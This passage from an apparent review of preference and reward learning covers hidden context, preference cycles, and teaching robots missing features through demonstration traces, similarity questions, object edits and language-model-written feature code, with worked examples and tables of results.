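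The Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If the information is worth −1 to 80 per cent of users and +10 to the rest, its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But users prefer including it in only 20 per cent of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

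*Distributional preference learning* gives each option a range of scores instead of a single one. It also computes r², the share of the variation in scores that the recorded inputs explain, which is 1 when hidden context has no effect. In a test on comparisons of chatbot answers, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, one version of the method gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined.

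Pooling these judgements also affected safety. The researchers tested the reward models on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. For each prompt, a model scored one safe answer and one harmful answer.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
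| Standard, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, combined data, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, combined data, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the first percentile of an answer's range of scores. It penalises answers that look good by one standard and bad by the other, even though the model never learns which standard a rater used. Representing the range did not help by itself, since the distributional model did worse than the standard one when the distributional model used average scores.

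A hidden context and carelessness both lower r², so a low r² alone doesn't identify the cause. To test a suspected cause, a designer can separate the data by rater or by instruction and check whether each part is more consistent than the whole, as it was here.

### Preferences that go in circles

Sometimes people prefer the window route to the bookcase route, the bookcase to the door, and the door to the window. A reward function would have to satisfy

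R(window) > R(bookcase) > R(door) > R(window),

which is impossible. As in the earlier cycle of four answers, adding a feature of the options would not help, so a cycle is not in itself evidence that one is missing. An owner who cares about distance to their own body, and stays in one chair, still has a consistent ranking of the routes. The robot may be unable to represent it, but it contains no cycle.

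Someone who is indifferent between three routes and answers at random will produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. Pooling answers from several people can also produce a cycle, even if each person is consistent. If three people rank the routes window–bookcase–door, bookcase–door–window and door–window–bookcase, two of the three prefer the window to the bookcase, two prefer the bookcase to the door, and two prefer the door to the window.

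One owner can produce the same cycle by sitting in a different chair for each ranking. In that case the robot does need more information, because the same route is safe when the owner sits in one chair and unpleasant when they sit in another. Once the robot records the chair, it can treat each chair as a different situation, and the cycle disappears. If one person's cycle persists when the questions are repeated in unchanged circumstances, no single reward function can represent their preferences.

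A designer can start with the tests that need nothing more from the owner, such as separating the data by person or shifting the paths, and ask questions only if those fail.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Repeat shuffled questions | Self-agreement is no higher than the model predicts |
| Inattention | Name the feature and ask about it | New answers settle its weight |
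| Learned feature fails in new surroundings | Shift the paths back by the distance the object moved | A known feature explains the push |
| Wrong idea of the options | Show the option the person seemed to reject | The person chooses it |
| Wrong choice model | Keep the features and change the model | The fit improves, including on new questions |
| Several people or circumstances | Separate the data | Each part is more consistent |
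| Missing feature | Compare paths that match in every known feature | The person consistently prefers one path |

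## How can people teach a new feature by demonstration?

If a coffee robot detects that it is missing a feature, asking its owner to demonstrate the whole task again has two drawbacks. A full demonstration reflects the owner's entire reward at once, so the robot has to work out both which properties of the path mattered and how much each one mattered. The owner also has no reason to demonstrate a bad path, so the robot never records an example of a cup that is too close.

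To teach a missing feature with FERL, the method in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, the owner only has to guide the robot's arm from states where the feature is strong to states where it is weak. Bobu and colleagues call this movement a *feature trace*. They reject the alternative of asking the owner to score individual states, perhaps from 0 to 100 for closeness to the owner's body, because the robot would need a very large number of scores and people are unreliable at giving precise ones.

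### From one movement to hundreds of comparisons

To teach closeness to their body, the owner places the robot's hand in front of their chest and guides it away until they feel comfortable. The robot assumes that the feature never increases along the way, so each state should score at least as high as every later one. A trace of n states gives n(n − 1)/2 ordered pairs. The traces in the 2022 experiments averaged 31 states, and a trace of that length gives 465 pairs. These pairs carry less information than 465 separate answers would, because they all come from one movement.

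A neural network φ learns to compute the new feature from the raw state. Its training uses the Bradley–Terry model, with the feature in place of the reward:

P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))]

L_order = −Σ ln P(s above s′), summed over all ordered pairs.

The model allows for some errors in the order, so the owner's hand can wobble a little. Suppose a trace has three states, at 10, 40 and 80 centimetres from the owner's chest. An untrained network gives them the values 1, 2 and 0, which puts the first two in the wrong order. Training might change the values to 2, 1 and 0.

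| Pair | Loss with values 1, 2, 0 | Loss with values 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm above 40 cm | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| 10 cm above 80 cm | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 40 cm above 80 cm | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Total | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Order within each trace isn't enough. Suppose the owner gives a second trace that leaves their chest to the left. The values 5, 4 and 3 fit it as well as 2, 1 and 0 do, but they would make a cup 80 centimetres to the left count as closer than a cup at the start of the first trace. FERL therefore assumes that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low value. It adds a second loss for every pair of starts and every pair of ends:

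L_same = −Σ [ln P(s above s′) + ln P(s′ above s)]

Each pair contributes the least, 1.39, when its two values are equal. If both traces have the values 2, 1 and 0, the pair of starts and the pair of ends contribute 2.77 in total. If the second trace has the values 5, 4 and 3 instead, they contribute 6.19. Training minimises L_order + λL_same, where λ sets the weight of L_same.

A trace shows the order of the states but not how steeply the feature changes between them. In the three-state example, if the ends have the values 2 and 0, the loss is lowest when the middle state has the value 1, whether the hand was then 20 or 60 centimetres from the chest. The shape of the learned feature can therefore depend on how fast the owner moved. An owner who cannot start at the feature's strongest value or finish at its weakest can give the actual start or finish as a percentage of the feature's range,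 such as a start at 30 per cent.

### Adding the feature to the reward

The robot adds the new feature to its set with a weight of 0, so its plan doesn't change yet. It then returns to the push it could not explain and updates the weights in the usual way. Suppose the push would have reduced the path's total closeness to the owner from 6 to 2, and the step size is 0.1. The new weight is

0 + 0.1 × (2 − 6) = −0.4.

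The robot now penalises closeness to its owner, so paths A and C no longer get the same reward. Each learned feature is normalised beforehand so that its weight is comparable with those of the other features.

In 2022, Bobu and colleagues extended FERL to robots that start with no features. The person teaches each feature, one at a time, and then gives a few demonstrations of the task. The robot uses these demonstrations to fit the feature weights by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

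### Six features on a real arm

The researchers first tested whether somebody who understood the algorithm could teach good features to a real seven-jointed arm. These were some of the traces:

| Feature | Where the trace starts | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Height above the table | High above the table | At the table |
| Cup angle | Cup upside down | Cup upright |
| Closeness to the laptop | Above the middle of the laptop | At the desired distance |
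| Closeness to a person | Directly in front of the person | Farther away in front than at the sides |

A fifth feature was closeness to a laptop standing where it had never stood during training, so the teacher gave traces with the laptop in several other places. The sixth had a high value above either of two objects and a somewhat lower value between them.

The researchers compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. The height and laptop features were good after only four traces. The feature for the two objects needed more traces, and even then the network learned only its general shape.

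The researchers also had to simplify the network's inputs. A full record of the arm and the objects had 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and the network often relied on spurious correlations between them. The researchers cut the record to 36 numbers and then trained each feature on either positions or orientations, but not both. A designer using FERL therefore still has to decide what the robot should consider.

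They then compared FERL with *deep inverse reinforcement learning*, which trains a neural network on demonstrations to compute the reward directly from the raw state. In one set of tests, the robot had two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third that mattered. The network received the two known features as well as the raw state, and its demonstrations were about twice as long as FERL's traces. FERL's reward was closer to the true one regardless of the number of traces or demonstrations. It improved steadily with more traces, while the network's reward showed no steady improvement with up to ten demonstrations.

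FERL also did better than the comparison method when the robot started with no features. For a reward with three features, FERL used up to 30 traces and three demonstrations, while the comparison method used 30 demonstrations. In the one-feature task, where the reward depended only on height above the table, the comparison method eventually did as well as FERL. The difference in the robots' actual behaviour was not significant across all the tasks, but it was significant when the researchers excluded the one-feature task.

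### Teachers who had never used the method

Because of the pandemic, 12 people used a mouse to drag a simulated arm instead of the real one, giving ten traces for each of three features. The features they taught were much better than untrained networks (p < 0.0001) and not significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.0964). Several participants said they knew which traces they wanted to give but found them hard to draw with a mouse.

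The researchers used these features to learn rewards and set the weights from the expert's pushes or demonstrations. The competing method had an advantage because it learned from the expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

| Features at the start | Who taught the new features | FERL's reward compared with the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Two known, one missing | Expert | More accurate (p < 0.0001) |
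| Two known, one missing | Novices | More accurate (p < 0.0001) |
| None | Expert | More accurate (p < 0.0001) |
| None | Novices | No significant difference |

One imprecise feature was still useful alongside two good ones, but a reward made entirely of imprecise features had no reliable advantage. The researchers hope that better traces from a real arm might change the latter result. The study provides little evidence about other kinds of teacher, because all 12 participants had technical backgrounds and 11 were men. The researchers also told participants which features to teach, whereas the coffee robot's owner has to identify the missing one.

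*Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study in which a person intervenes when a robot makes a mistake. The robot learns a feature that describes the failure and uses it to adjust its behaviour. In an experiment with 48 people and a set of household tasks, adding these features improved the robot's performance and people's ratings of workload, usability and trust. The experiment compared this robot with one that added no features, so it doesn't show whether interventions teach features better than traces do.

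### Asking which movements are alike

People may care about a feature that they cannot easily demonstrate on its own. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives them the simpler task of picking the two most similar trajectories out of three that the robot shows them. If people judge similarity by the features they care about, their choices reveal those features without anyone having to name them.

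A network turns each trajectory into an embedding, and training moves similar trajectories together and dissimilar ones apart. Let d be the squared distance between two embeddings, P₁ and P₂ the trajectories that the person picked, and N the one left over. The loss is

max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₂, N) + α, 0),

where α is the margin by which the odd one out should be farther away.

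For example, the coffee robot shows its owner paths A and C, which differ only in how close they pass to the owner, and path D, which is higher than A but equally far from the owner. The owner picks A and D as the most similar pair. Suppose the embedding is a single number, α is 0.5, and the untrained network places A at 0, C at 0.1 and D at 1. The squared distances are 1 between A and D, 0.01 between A and C, and 0.81 between D and C, so the loss is 1.49 + 0.69 = 2.18. If training moves D to 0.1 and C to 1, the loss falls to zero. The embedding now places A and C far apart, although the owner never mentioned their body.

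The robot then learns each person's reward from ordinary comparisons, using the embedding as its feature set. In simulations with a robot arm, each trajectory was a list of 2,037 numbers, and the simulated person cared about four features. SIRL did no better than the alternatives with 100 similarity questions, but with 1,000 it predicted new preferences better than networks trained on preference comparisons or networks trained without any human input. The networks trained on comparisons often did worse than a network with random weights, probably because they had learned features that were only correlated with the preferences in their training data.

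Ten people, most with technical backgrounds, then answered 100 similarity questions each. Their combined answers produced an embedding that was twice as good as a random network at predicting the two features in the study. It also improved predictions of each person's preferences (p = 0.025), even when the researchers left out that person's own similarity answers (p = 0.043). But the gain was much smaller than in the simulations.

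Bobu and colleagues caution that they had described the two features to participants beforehand, which almost "engineered" what people would pay attention to. Some participants found it hard to judge similarity when both features changed at once, and others changed their judgement when viewing the scene from another angle. Similarity questions can also miss a feature. If the owner found A and C alike because they were thinking about the laptop, the network would learn to ignore the difference between them. Sharing the questions among many people reduces the work for each but is less likely to capture a concern that only one of them has.

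*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, 2025) avoids extra questions by learning features from what people do while they explore a robot's possible behaviours. Twenty-five people designed signals for a robot called Kuri in an open-ended activity. Another 42 people then tried out the resulting features, which did better than features learned without human input on four measures, including completeness and simplicity.

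### Moving the objects instead of the arm

Some preferences don't concern the robot's arm. An owner who dislikes having a cup of water next to the laptop cannot show this by pushing the robot, because the push doesn't change the distance between the cup and the laptop. Even when a preference concerns the arm, a trace away from the laptop may also lead away from a cup beside it, which makes it unclear which object the person means.

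*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* extends feature traces from moving the robot's arm to changing the objects around it. In its method, FERRET, the robot repeats the same motion while a person rearranges the objects until the motion is acceptable. If the person gradually slides a laptop out of the way, the feature's value falls at each step, which gives the same kind of ordered pairs as an arm trace. People can do this in extended reality, where they can start a virtual arm above the laptop without risk or swap a full cup for an empty one.

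The researchers compared FERL's original network with two new designs. The *relational* model describes each object by its type, attributes such as "open" or "hot", and position relative to the robot's hand. Moving the laptop to the right therefore has the same effect as moving the hand to the left. The *graph* model also represents how objects are placed relative to each other, and learns which relationships matter. It has two versions, Graph and SoftGraph, the second of which limits the influence of large or distant objects but considers only relationships between pairs.

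| What the robot should learn | Kind of trace | FERL | Relational | Graph and SoftGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Arm | Learned it | Learned it | Learned it, but Graph needed more traces |
| Avoid the laptop | Object | Found only small areas above the laptop | Learned it | Avoided too wide an area |
| Avoid the laptop but not the cup beside it | Arm | Avoided the area around both | Avoided the area around both | Avoided the area around both |
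| Avoid the laptop but not the cup beside it | Object | Did not link the feature to the laptop | Close to the true feature | Avoided too wide an area |
| Avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup | Arm | Learned the same feature for open and closed cups | Less accurate than the graph models with a closed cup | Almost no error with a closed cup |

For the last task, the researchers added traces in which the cup is closed and the feature should stay constant. FERL could not use these traces because it has no input for whether a cup is open.

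The second task is the best evidence for moving objects rather than the arm, because arm traces misled all the models, while object traces let the relational model identify the laptop. None of the tasks tested a preference about the distance between two objects on the table, although this is the clearest case of something an arm movement cannot convey. The researchers made all the traces themselves and did not run a user study, so it is unknown whether other people would give traces this clear, or when they would choose to move an object instead of the arm.

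The coffee robot's owner could use the same idea by moving their chair back while the robot repeated its path, as long as the owner was among the objects the robot recorded.

### When a feature matters only sometimes

The closed cup shows that a feature's importance can depend on the situation. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a robot that can pass directly over a stove that is off but should stay well away from a hot one. A single fixed weight on distance from the stove is wrong in one of these situations.

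One solution is a *calibrated feature*, a network that takes the original feature and the full state and returns an adjusted value. When the stove is off, every distance should get the same value, say 1. Suppose that when the stove is hot, the value rises from 0.2 nearby to 1 far away. If the weight is 2, moving away from a hot stove raises the reward by 1.6, while moving away from a cold one doesn't change it. The weight still represents how much the person values safety, so the robot can reuse the calibrated feature for someone who values safety less.

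To teach a calibrated feature, a person compares two states and picks the one where the robot better respects a particular feature, such as distance to the stove. They can also answer that the two are equal, from which the robot learns where the feature doesn't matter. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model again.

In simulations, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues compared this approach with networks that learned the effect of context from general preferences. After equal amounts of initial teaching, learning an equally accurate reward with calibrated features took as few as a tenth as many preference comparisons. With five to ten comparisons, the rewards learned with calibrated features were up to 15 per cent more accurate. The advantage was smaller when all three features depended on context.

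Twelve people then taught a robot how it should carry sharp utensils near a person and a stove. They rated the calibrated features above the original ones after 25 questions, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100. For distance to a person, six participants had similar preferences, while the other six described five different variations. A single calibrated feature learned from everybody's answers would therefore have suited only some of them.

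The method did not always learn when a feature stops mattering. In simulations where the stove's heat could take any value, the learned features did not fully capture that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off, the case that motivated the method. The researchers attribute this to randomly chosen questions that did not cover the full range. They did not find the same failure in the user study, which used a few fixed levels of heat and sharpness.

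### Features that are hard to show

All these methods depend on the person having some idea of what the robot lacks. If the robot asks for a trace right after the person pushes it, they probably know what they were trying to correct, but someone who only feels uneasy around the robot may not know what is missing. Calibrated features require even more knowledge, because the person has to say which existing feature depends on the situation. Similarity questions require the least knowledge, but the trajectories must differ in the missing feature and the person must notice the difference.

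The person must also be able to make the feature stronger or weaker. Moving a cup away from one's chest is easy, but Bobu and colleagues doubt that people would know how to give a trace for something as abstract as comfort. Slowing down near objects is hard to demonstrate in an informative way, and a strict limit is hard to teach because the feature jumps instead of changing gradually. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could choose the starting positions by training several networks on the same traces and asking for new traces where their predictions differ.

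Even a clear trace can teach the wrong feature if another feature changes along with the right one. For example, if the owner always sits beside the laptop, closeness to the laptop changes along with closeness to the owner. Traces in several directions, with the owner in different chairs, would help separate the two. Afterwards, the robot could check whether the new feature explains the original push, or show the owner how it would now behave. Bobu and colleagues propose both checks but did not test them.

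Finally, the robot must sense whatever the person is trying to teach. For FERRET, researchers typed in whether each cup was open, but a household robot would have to detect this itself.

Cameras record far more, but learning a concept from images usually takes an unrealistic number of human answers. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2022) reduces that number with a simulator. People first teach the concept using a few exact measurements, such as object positions. The robot then uses what it learned to label a lot of simulated sensor data, and trains on those labels. This works for concepts such as one object being above another, but the simulator must supply measurements from which the concept can be computed.

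## How can people add a feature in words?

The coffee robot's owner could say "keep that away from me" much faster than they could guide its arm through several feature traces. But the robot can use the remark only if something turns it into a procedure for computing a feature. Before language models could write such procedures, people had to show what their words meant by giving examples.

### Teaching a word through examples

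*Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) introduces a system called PRESCA and tests it in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. An agent has to deliver a ladder. It can make one from a plank or fetch a broken one from a storage area and repair it. The user wants it to stay out of the storage area, but the agent works from images, and "storage area" isn't in the vocabulary it shares with the user.

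Each concept in that vocabulary is a yes-or-no feature that a classifier computes from an image. To learn a new concept, PRESCA shows the user images, and the user says whether the concept applies to each one. Choosing the images at random would waste the user's time because most concepts are rare. If the agent were in the storage area in 2 per cent of images, the user would have to label about 5,000 images to find 100 positive examples.

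PRESCA asks fewer questions by using what the user knows about cause and effect. The system already has a concept for picking up a broken ladder, and the user explains that the agent must be in the storage area to do this. The agent then acts at random until it picks one up, and the state just before that must be a positive example of being in the storage area. After finding 40 positive examples, PRESCA explores nearby states, which probably share the concept, and asks the user to label them. It trains the classifier on 100 positive and 200 negative examples and penalises the agent heavily in any state where the classifier returns "yes".

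The retrained agent delivered the ladder on all ten maps without entering the storage area, which an agent with the original reward always entered. The simulated user, who never made a mistake, had to label 303 images. When the nearest known concept was two or three causal steps away, the user had to label about 380 images and draw 15 or 30 boxes around the relevant parts of images. Later users can reuse the concept without repeating this work, but 300 labels are a lot to ask of someone who has already said what they want. The words themselves contributed nothing, since PRESCA would have learned the same classifier if the user had called the storage area "zone seven".

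### Letting a language model propose the feature

A language model already associates "laptop" with electronics and "spill" with damage. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, use this knowledge to find missing features in demonstrations. Their method, ALGAE, repeats four steps:

1. The robot plans the best path under its current reward.
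2. A language model receives that path, the person's demonstration, a description of the scene and the current feature list. It names one new feature that would explain why the demonstration was better.
3. The language model writes code to compute the feature.
4. The robot refits its weights by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and plans again. If the new path still differs too much from the demonstration, the process starts over.

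The researchers removed one feature at a time from a simulated arm carrying coffee, then tested the learned reward on new destinations. In the table, a score of 1 is the best possible path and 0 is the worst. Randomly chosen paths scored between 0.36 and 0.39.

| Missing feature | ALGAE | Language model proposes all features at once | Language model proposes features and weights | Reward learned from raw states |
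|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Height above the table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Cup angle | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Distance to a person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

ALGAE's advantage was clearest for the laptop. For distance to a person, it did no better than a language model that wrote the whole reward in one go. The averages come from only three random seeds, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

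When the language model proposed all the features at once, it included many irrelevant ones. In tests with Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, the model listed the robot's position relative to every object in a cluttered room, and ALGAE's lead grew. Adding one feature at a time and refitting the weights each time gives the robot a basis for deciding when to stop adding features.

But the experiments made stopping easier than it would be in a home. The researchers decided whether two paths were close enough by comparing them on the true features, which a robot with a missing feature doesn't have. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could judge the robot's behaviour instead.

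### A preference that nobody mentioned

People also reveal preferences by behaving differently in similar situations. In an example from *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), a person steers the robot Spot to a bin under the instruction "throw away the can". The person steers it straight ahead when a shirt is on the floor, but around a drill. The instruction is the same both times, so it cannot explain the detour.

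The method tells a language model which objects are in each scene and that the person's behaviour changed. The model lists preferences that could explain the change, with a probability for each. In a second query, it picks out the objects that matter under the most likely preference. After seeing a detour around a drill, the robot Spot avoided a laptop but walked across a pair of trousers, although neither had appeared in its training.

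The robot measures the language model's uncertainty by the entropy of its probabilities, −Σ p ln p, and asks the person when the entropy exceeds 1. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39, so the robot would accept the first explanation. Four equally likely explanations have an entropy of 1.39, so the robot would ask.

In simulations of nine common preferences, such as sweeping food around a hot stove, the method tended to do better than one that used only the instruction, but its advantage was significant for only four. The researchers then asked 12 people for more personal preferences, such as their favourite food. Participants found describing a preference less frustrating and less effort than editing a list of relevant features (p < 0.001 for both). Robots that used these descriptions also did better than robots that used only the instruction (p < 0.05).

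The language model is given only how each scene began, with no details of the person's path, so it can infer that the robot should avoid drills but not how much room to leave.

### One remark, three edits

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes FLEX, a method that uses an owner's remarks to add, broaden and remove features. Suppose the coffee robot's features are the cup's angle and its distance to a wooden bowl, and the owner says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

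FLEX first prompts a language model to check whether the current features cover the remark. They don't, so the language model generates a new feature, distance to the laptop, and a Python function to compute it. The prompt includes sample code for distance to a book, which adds up how far the robot's hand comes inside a margin of 0.4 around the book. If the hand is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 from the book at three moments, the sample code returns 0 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4.

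Next, the language model states the purpose of the remark in a sentence or two, for example that liquid damages electronics. It then checks whether any feature should cover more objects. FLEX has a list of properties for every object, and "electronic" appears under both the laptop and the phone. The language model therefore replaces the laptop function with one that applies to every object with that property.

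Finally, the language model decides whether the robot still needs each feature. It removes the bowl feature and keeps the cup's angle, since a tilted cup spills. The researchers ask about one feature at a time because this gave more consistent answers than asking about the whole list. This step, called masking, comes last so that the decision applies to each feature's final form. The robot then uses demonstrations to refit the weights that determine how much each remaining feature matters.

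To test whether all three edits are necessary, the researchers built grid worlds in which a robot must reach a goal. In one, the robot's features are its distance to the goal and its distance to a fridge, and it hears "Don't burn yourself on the stove." It should add a feature for the stove, broaden that feature to heat sources so it also covers a kettle, and drop the fridge feature. Other scenarios require only some of these edits. Scores again run from 0 to 1.

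| Method | Add | Generalise | Mask | Add and mask | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ALGAE, which only adds | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Masking an exhaustive list | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| One unstructured prompt | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

The researchers designed each scenario around particular edits, so methods without those edits unsurprisingly did badly. The unstructured prompt is a fairer comparison because it could make any change. It performed erratically, scoring 0.99 on a task that needed two edits but 0.64 on one that needed a single addition. Every method used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and a stronger one might need less guidance.

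The individual edits aren't fully reliable either. In 105 separate trials, adding went wrong 8.6 per cent of the time, generalising 5.7 per cent and masking 3.8 per cent. If these errors were independent, all three edits would be right for about 83 per cent of remarks.

### The case against keeping every feature

A robot that only adds features will accumulate irrelevant ones, because people's remarks can be mistaken or apply only for a while. The researchers simulated this on an arm with a sequence of five remarks:

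| Stage | Scene | Remark | Edit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bowl | "Go near the bowl" (a mistake) | Add the bowl |
| 2 | Bowl and laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop" | Add the laptop |
| 3 | Bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Mask the bowl |
| 4 | Phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | None yet |
| 5 | Phone alone | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Generalise to electronics |

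At stage 4 the robot behaves perfectly, but only because avoiding the laptop also keeps the coffee away from the phone. The owner has no reason to complain until somebody removes the laptop. The same thing happened to the robot whose owner always sat beside the laptop.

The researchers ran similar sequences with a lit candle near flammable objects and a bowling ball near fragile ones. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two remarks and still did well on earlier and later stages. The other methods needed more remarks, and their performance declined as they accumulated spurious features.

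An extra feature can cause harm. For example, suppose the laptop is on the left and the bowl on the right, and the owner demonstrates a path that is one unit farther from the laptop and one unit nearer the bowl than the robot's own path. A weight of 2 on distance from the laptop gives the demonstration an advantage of 2. Weights of 1 on distance from the laptop and −1 on distance from the bowl give it the same advantage. If someone then puts the bowl beside the laptop, moving one unit away from both earns 2 under the first weights but 1 − 1 = 0 under the second, so a robot with the second set has no reason to avoid the laptop.

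Near-duplicate features are also a problem, because feedback can't separate the weights of two features that always have the same value. This happens when a robot has one feature for laptops and another for electronics, and the laptop is the only device in the room. If the robot puts all the weight on the laptop feature, it will carry coffee over a phone that appears later. FLEX avoids this by replacing the narrow feature with a broad one instead of keeping both, which also keeps the feature list short enough for the robot to learn the weights from little feedback.

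Removing features is also risky, because missing features did more harm than irrelevant ones in Milli and colleagues' simulations of obedience. FLEX masks features based on the task description and the owner's remarks. If the owner pushed the robot to teach it to keep its distance from their body, but never mentioned this aloud, a remark about the laptop could lead FLEX to mask the distance feature.

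### Twelve people correct a simulated arm

The researchers also had 12 people, five of them new to robots, type corrections for FLEX, ALGAE and the masking method. Each method went through a five-stage sequence like the one above. The table gives the p-values for FLEX's higher ratings:

| What participants rated | FLEX against ALGAE | FLEX against masking |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what they wanted | 0.006 | 0.031 |
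| Avoiding unintended changes | 0.047 | 0.074 |

Participants also rated FLEX above ALGAE for task performance (p = 0.035). FLEX had the highest average ratings for ease of use and collaboration, but those differences were not significant.

The participants watched the arm in simulation because some of the rival methods made it move erratically. The researchers told them which preference to teach and showed them the ideal path next to the robot's current one. The study therefore tested whether people can describe a known discrepancy, which is easier than working out why a robot makes them uneasy. Afterwards, the researchers combined the typed remarks with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX learned the intended rewards by the end of the sequences.

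### Using words without changing the feature list

A robot can also extend an old reward to new objects without editing its features. In GIFT, a method by Amin and colleagues, a language model compares demonstrations with ordinary robot paths and infers a purpose, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot later meets modelling clay, the language model matches it to the paintbrush from training, and the robot scores the clay as if it were a paintbrush. A toothbrush is closer to a paintbrush than clay is in both looks and name, but it doesn't serve the purpose, so the robot treats it as irrelevant.

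GIFT was better than its closest rivals at predicting which of two paths a simulated person would prefer. Its advantage was 20 per cent for packing a bag and filling a drawer, and 7 per cent for carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. GIFT fails if the language model infers a purpose at the wrong level. If the inferred purpose were "set aside painting supplies", for instance, the clay would count as irrelevant.

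Masked IRL, by Hwang and colleagues, works on the nineteen raw numbers that describe the coffee scene. A language model marks which of them matter for an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". During training, the method changes each irrelevant number at random and adds a penalty of

λ × |reward after the change − reward before it|.

If moving the table changed the reward from 3 to 5, the penalty would be 2λ. Training with this penalty leads the network to ignore the table. Because the network still receives every number, it can recover if the language model wrongly marks one as irrelevant. Deleting the marked numbers worked poorly with the language model's imperfect choices. A network that received the instruction but was trained without the penalty needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

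People often leave out part of an instruction. If someone says only "Stay away", Masked IRL uses a language model to infer what they were avoiding by comparing their demonstration with the shortest path. The model inferred the right meaning 76.4 per cent of the time in tests where the person cared about only one of three things. Clarifying instructions raised the share of selected numbers that were relevant from 53 to 71 per cent, while the share of relevant numbers that were selected fell slightly, from 91 to 88 per cent.

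### When the code or the common sense is wrong

A feature with the right name may not compute what the owner meant. FLEX's sample code for the arm averages the score over all matching objects. Suppose a path scores 0.4 for coming too close to a laptop. If three other electronic devices are in the room, well out of the way, the average drops to 0.1, and with the same weight, the penalty for endangering the laptop is only a quarter as large. The sample code also ignores height. That works if the owner is worried about spills, because coffee falls, but not if the owner is worried that the arm will knock something over.

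The prompt also limits what the language model can propose, because it specifies a feature based on the robot's position relative to objects in the scene. That is a poor fit for "don't leave water next to my laptop". Broadening a feature depends on which properties are listed. For example, "electronic" covers a phone but not a paper notebook, which coffee would also ruin. A feature trace could test the finished code, because the number the code returns should change steadily as the owner guides the arm away from the object.

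FLEX's designers acknowledge that it handles widely held preferences well but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. Most people would agree with them that the wooden bowl is irrelevant to carrying coffee, but an owner who inherited the bowl might not. If the owner says "keep away from the bowl", the language model may broaden the feature to all dishes, or drop it later as irrelevant to spills. Having the model ask when it is uncertain doesn't help if it is confident in a wrong explanation. Someone might steer around the drill because it belongs to a neighbour, but the model could confidently settle on "avoid electronics", which is a natural explanation, and never ask.

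FLEX also ignores what a remark such as "stay even further away from the laptop" implies about weights. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, address the opposite case, in which the features are fixed and the remark changes their weights. A language model estimates which weights a remark is about, how much each should change and how confident it is. The robot combines these estimates with the person's push. Under QuickLAP's assumptions, the best change to a feature's weight works out as

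(Δ + μ/s) / (1/v + 1/s),

where Δ is the push's effect on the feature and μ is the change that the remark suggests. The variance s is small when the language model is confident, and v is large when the remark concerns that feature.

Suppose a push raises both laptop distance and height by 0.5, and the owner says "even further from the laptop". For the laptop, let μ = 1, s = 0.25 and v = 1. The laptop weight rises by (0.5 + 4) / (1 + 4) = 0.9, compared with 0.5 from the push alone. The remark doesn't mention height, so for height v is only 0.01 and s is so large that the terms containing it are negligible. The height weight rises by only 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, which almost eliminates the unintended learning.

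In simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, QuickLAP reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70 per cent compared with learning from pushes alone or combining pushes and words by simple rules. But it cannot add a feature, so if the owner says "keep it away from me, and even further from the laptop", the robot would need FLEX for the first half of the sentence and QuickLAP for the second.

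## How can users of recommender systems introduce their own concepts?

Someone who asks a dealer for a "safe" car, or a film service for something "thought-provoking", uses a word that the catalogue doesn't define and that other customers may use differently. The service has to learn what this person means by the word and how much it matters to them. By contrast, a language model can write code for distance to a laptop because the robot records where the laptop is.

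### Learning just enough about a "safe" car

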